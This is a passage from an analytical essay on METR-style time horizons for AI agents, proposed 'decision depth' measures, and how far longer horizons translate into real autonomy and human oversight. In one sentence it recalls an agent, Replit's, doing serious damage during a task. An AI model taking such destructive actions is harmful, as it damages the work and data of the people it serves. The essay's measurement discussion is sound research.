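| Steps or tokens | Only roughly | No | Partly, but struggling agents also take more steps | No, because the content of a step varies |
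| Consequential decisions | Only as an expert's guess | Only with a fixed reference agent | Untested | Only with the same threshold and division into actions |
| Irreversible actions | Those the task requires, but not the agent's accidents | Mostly, though permissions and backups matter | Largely untested | Roughly |
| Delay before feedback | Often | Partly, since an agent can write its own tests | Probably, on limited evidence | The unit is the same, but its effect may vary |

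The number of steps an agent takes predicts failure only imperfectly. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) divided its tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns that models took. Success generally fell as turns rose, but the middle group and the group with the most turns were about equally difficult, and both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the latter. Some models may have stopped before exploring a task fully, which would make the task look shorter than it is.

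Human time has the best record in the table, and its main advantage is that it stays the same when someone releases a new model. Bercovich, who reviews tasks for the Terminal-Bench benchmark, says many tasks that seemed reasonable for its second edition would now be too easy. Their human times haven't changed, so those times can still be used to measure agents' progress.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, provide the strongest evidence for human time as a measure. They estimated each task's difficulty only from which models passed it, then compared it with METR's human times. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to tasks about 2.26 times as long. They then used this line to convert models' abilities into task lengths, and found that the length of task models could complete doubled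 about every six months.

The relationship is weaker in a collection of 17 benchmarks that includes METR's tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.42 between difficulty and human time on the tasks that had human times. Bercovich gives reasons to expect exceptions. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but GPT-5 once got stuck in a simple text editor.

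### Expressing ability in any unit

METR's method expresses ability in minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian describe a general procedure that would work with any annotation of a task, including decision depth. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability from the pattern of successes and failures.
2. Fit a curve f that predicts a task's difficulty from its annotation.
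3. For each system, find the difficulty θ* at which it succeeds half the time, and convert it back into units of the annotation.

The horizon is then

$$H = f^{-1}(\theta^{*})$$

Suppose difficulty starts at zero and rises by 0.5 with each consequential decision. If a system succeeds half the time at a difficulty of 3, it has a horizon of six decisions.

Any annotation can produce such a number, so Nguyen and Fithian offer five questions for judging whether the number means anything:

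- Are the tasks representative of the real work one cares about?
- Do one difficulty per task and one ability per system describe the results well enough?
- Does the annotation have an objective meaning that captures the right thing and is the same for every task, and can people measure it well?
- Does it predict which tasks the systems fail?
- Does an equal increase mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

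Their analysis tests the last two questions for human time and assumes that it passes the first three. Decision depth would have trouble with the third, because its meaning depends on the threshold, the reference agent and the harness. Nobody knows how decision depth would do on the last two. Going from two decisions to four might add much more difficulty than going from 20 to 22, or much less.

Nguyen and Fithian also provide a useful standard for the fourth question. They draw a line on which difficulty rises by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the annotation, which means the annotation explains half of the variation in difficulty. If the fitted curve is much flatter than this line while tasks still vary widely in difficulty, either difficulty is hard to predict or the annotation is the wrong one.

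### The missing test

The obvious test is to annotate the same tasks with both human time and decision depth, then see which better predicts difficulty on tasks not used to fit the curves. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Ge and colleagues came closest to measuring decision depth. They predicted the difficulty of tasks in four coding benchmarks from the task description, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code. A language model also graded each task on 15 features, such as how easy the result is to verify and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. The predictions beat a simple baseline on new tasks and on entire benchmarks left out of the fitting. But all the features came from written material, and none came from rerunning a task with a decision changed.

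Krsteski and Meyer predicted the difficulty of tasks from their 17 benchmarks before any run, using features such as the length of the description and how uncertain small models were when reading a plan for the task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was about 0.40 when other tasks from the same benchmark were available for fitting, and 0.23 when they weren't. An annotation that works on one benchmark may therefore fail on another.

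Krsteski and Meyer also criticize the score that Ge and colleagues used, AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. They got an AUC of 0.715 while assigning the same difficulty to every task, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A fair test of decision depth needs to compare annotations on the same agents, using a score that depends on how accurately task difficulty is predicted, such as the average squared error of the predicted success rates.

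METR's tasks are a good place to start measuring decision depth, since they already have human times and belong to 79 families. Pan and colleagues found 112 usable forks in released runs of METR's AI research tasks, although their method wasn't meant to find every consequential decision in a task.

The test could use two versions of decision depth. For the first, engineers could list the consequential decisions in each task before any agent attempts it, with at least two engineers per task to show how much their counts differ. For the second, researchers could rerun a reference agent at its uncertain steps, using a fixed harness and threshold. The reference agent should not be one of the systems whose results are being predicted, because its successes and failures help determine the count. For tasks it always fails, researchers would need to use the engineers' counts.

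The analysis could follow Nguyen and Fithian by dividing the 79 families into five groups and predicting each group from curves fitted to the other four. Each family would stay within one group because related tasks share tricks and required knowledge. One set of predictions would use human time, another decision depth, and a third both. If the third set were the most accurate, each measure would add information the other lacked. If human time alone predicted best, decision depth might be a poor measure of difficulty, or the decision counts might be too noisy.

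With one task from each family, six uncertain steps per task and 192 reruns of each option, the reruns would equal about 91,000 full runs. Measuring the gaps to within 20 points instead of 10 would reduce that to about 23,000. At $1 per run, the larger version would cost about $91,000, but METR's longest tasks would cost far more than $1 per run.

A smaller study could begin with tasks that take humans a similar amount of time but produce very different agent results, such as the 90-minute to three-hour tasks that GPT-5 either always passed or always failed. If the engineers counted no more decisions in the tasks GPT-5 failed than in those it passed, there would be little reason to do the reruns.

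## Does a longer time horizon mean more autonomy?

Longer time horizons would mean more autonomy if four things were true. Longer tasks would have to leave more of the decisions to the agent. The agent would have to be reliable enough, or its results easy enough to check, that nobody needed to supervise the work. The work people want done would have to resemble METR's tasks. And people would have to let the agent carry on without them. Each is partly true, mainly for software whose results a computer can check.

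### Horizons in November 2026

For METR's update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that cites The Information, Faisal (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal adds that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original study.

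Both figures are uncertain because the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so a rise to 40 hours is 1.7 doublings. If METR overestimated the human times for the week-long tasks by a factor of two and got the shorter ones right, the horizon rose only to 20 hours, which is 0.7 doublings. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone included both 20 and 40 hours.

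Even so, horizons have risen faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had by then solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, though only four of them reliably. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is near the top of the January range but well below the March guess.

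The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Faisal quotes METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A design could narrowly reach the bar and still not be worth using, but Newsroom America's account leaves out the improvement that the ratings show. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

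METR has too few judgment tasks to predict how fast models will improve at them. Training may explain why models are weak at these tasks. As Scholl argued, developers can train models directly on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

### Who makes the decisions

In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent that works five times as fast would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours.

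An agent that replaces more serial labor can also take over decisions. A developer might once have split a week's work into ten requests, reading each result before choosing what to ask for next. If an agent can take the whole week's work as one request, it also makes the nine choices in between. Agents have done jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though not perfectly. Cotra's examples include writing a web browser, writing a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions for the computer) and porting a large game. But these jobs had unusually precise specifications, so someone had already made many of the decisions.

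Some decisions stay with people however long the tasks become. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The intern's tasks could grow from days to weeks while people kept making all of those decisions.

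None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchange with a person, so they can't show how an agent and a person would share the decisions in a long project. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets the usual feedback from a manager on a three-year project, or could do the whole job alone. These are very different amounts of autonomy, but Kwa writes that "there is no right answer" because the suite has no tasks that involve this kind of exchange.

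Feedback from a person can make a horizon much longer. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) used records from November 2025 to compare Claude's success rates with the time the same tasks would take a person. The task length at which Claude succeeded half the time was longer in the company's chat app than through its API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. In chat, a person reads each answer, supplies missing information and asks for changes, while a program that calls the API often uses the first answer it gets.

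The half-life model shows how large this effect could be. With d decisions per minute and a failure rate of q per decision, the half-life is about 0.69/(dq). If the user makes a share m of the decisions, always correctly, and catches a share v of the model's errors on the rest, the half-life becomes

$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{d\,(1-m)\;q\,(1-v)}$$

When the user makes half the decisions and catches half the remaining errors, the agent's half-life is four times as long. An agent that has a one-hour horizon when working alone would have a four-hour horizon in chat, although it is no better at making decisions.

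Similarly, in the database migration, if the user tells the agent how to match customers and when to delete the old column, the agent makes only three of the five consequential decisions. An agent that gets 10.9% of such decisions fatally wrong then succeeds 71% of the time instead of 56%, although the task would take a human just as long. In this case, the agent succeeds more often because it has less autonomy.

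Human turns may not explain the whole difference between chat and the API. People may bring different kinds of tasks to chat, or give up early on the ones that go badly. Anthropic also had Claude answer the questions about each record, so the success rates are Claude's judgments of its own work, not test results.

### When a person can stop checking

A 50% success rate is useful to someone who can quickly tell success from failure. Suppose a task would take a person T hours and the agent succeeds with probability p. The person spends c hours checking the result, and does the whole task over if the agent failed. Delegating the task then saves an average of

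$$pT - c$$

hours. For a 40-hour task at 50% success, that is 20 − c. If the person can run a set of tests in an hour, delegation saves 19 hours. If checking means 25 hours of reading code and repeating experiments, the person loses five hours and would have done better to start alone.

Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to detect. If METR's formula with a slope of 1 held that far from the middle of the curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 49 minutes at 98%. METR can't confirm such a figure with its tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than the 228 in the whole suite that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed. Almost none of the required tasks could be faulty, because if 2% of them were impossible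 to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

METR has also tried to measure directly how much human work remains. In the pilot study for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which saved nearly half of the human work. But this was one task with an easily measured result, and the study doesn't show how either model would have done alone.

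The ease of checking also affects whether agents can take on projects far longer than their horizons. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is nearly impossible to divide among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is easier to divide, and people nearly always split up projects that take years. If every long project were a collection of shorter tasks, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work and others doing it.

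How consistently an agent completes a long project depends partly on whether it can find and redo the parts it got wrong. Suppose a project has ten parts and the agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If nobody can tell which parts are wrong, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If each part has a reliable test and the agent can make up to five independent attempts at it, the project succeeds 73% of the time. With up to ten attempts per part, it succeeds 99% of the time. The agent's horizon is the same in all three cases. Repeated attempts help much less if the agent fails the same part every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon.

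Cotra doubts that dividing a project into parts will fully work, because the people working on it benefit from understanding the whole. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this understanding might itself take two months. Dividing a project shortens the chains of decisions within each part, but every part then depends on the plan. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A team can do independent parts in parallel, so team time would be closer to decision depth than one person's working time is.

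### Work unlike METR's tasks

Horizons are far shorter for some other kinds of work. Kwa estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

A more important difference for autonomy is whether the work has a clear standard of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but object that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

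The rejections are good evidence that these agents could not yet carry out a research project alone, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because showing growth takes at least two measurements. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose over the past year, so models are improving at some open-ended work too. We have no common scale for comparing that improvement with a 3.6-month doubling time.

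Agents also do worse on the real work of AI companies than METR's horizons might suggest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Their success varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

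In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Faisal gives Naam's 80% horizons for real work as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons for comparable models were about six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long). Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

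An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because a necessary file is missing. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks at every length are impossible, and that success on the rest follows METR's formula with a slope of 1. The impossible tasks then shorten the measured 50% horizon by 30% and the 80% horizon by 75%. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero however good the agent is. Real assignments probably include more impossible tasks than a benchmark whose designers have checked every task, so the ratios of 33 and 41 may exaggerate the difference in ability.

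The gap is smaller at 50% success, but still large. Completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, which is 13 to 20 times shorter than a 40-hour week. Some of this gap may come from a difference in whose working time is measured. METR's human times are closer to a newcomer's. If OpenAI measured its tasks in its own researchers' time, and newcomers there were slower by the same factor as METR's contractors were compared with its maintainers, a three-hour task could take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours.

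Naam's comparison therefore shows that an agent with a 40-hour horizon on METR's scale may replace only a few hours of an experienced employee's work. The employee's hours are the ones that matter to a company deciding what to hand over. The comparison doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

### How long people let agents run

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the coding agent Claude Code and with Anthropic's API. The 99.9th percentile of Claude Code run length nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Only one run in a thousand lasted longer than that, and typical runs were much shorter.

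METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours at the time, but Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures directly. The five hours are human working time, and METR's agents work without interruptions or real consequences. In practice, Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

Runs lengthened smoothly, which suggests that users were gradually giving the agent larger tasks or more freedom. If model ability had set the limit, runs would probably have lengthened in jumps with each new model. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Run length also depends on what people are working on. Anthropic suggests that users may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work after the holidays.

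Some of the restraint may be sensible. An agent that can finish most tasks alone can still do serious damage on one of them, as Replit's did, and longer runs give it more chances to do so.

Claude Code's users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users gave it full automatic approval, which lets it act without asking first, in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped approving each action in advance and started stepping in when something looked wrong. Counting interruptions alone would therefore suggest that experienced users gave the agent less autonomy, even though it made more of the decisions under their supervision.

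Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic employees intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This is some of the best evidence that ability and autonomy rose together, although employees of an AI company may be unusually good at choosing tasks for agents.

Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less human work. Kwa argues that doubling a horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that each take more work to fix. Anthropic's counts don't rule out that the total time spent on interventions stayed the same, which would have happened if the average intervention had become 64% longer, for example rising from 5 minutes to about 8.

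The March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers a week of use in February, three months after the release of Opus 4.5. The share of use in which people collaborate with Claude had risen slightly since November, both in chat and through the API. People were also bringing a wider range of tasks to chat, so collaboration could have increased overall even if some kinds of work became more automated. Coding, for example, continued to move from collaborative chats to automated workflows in the API.
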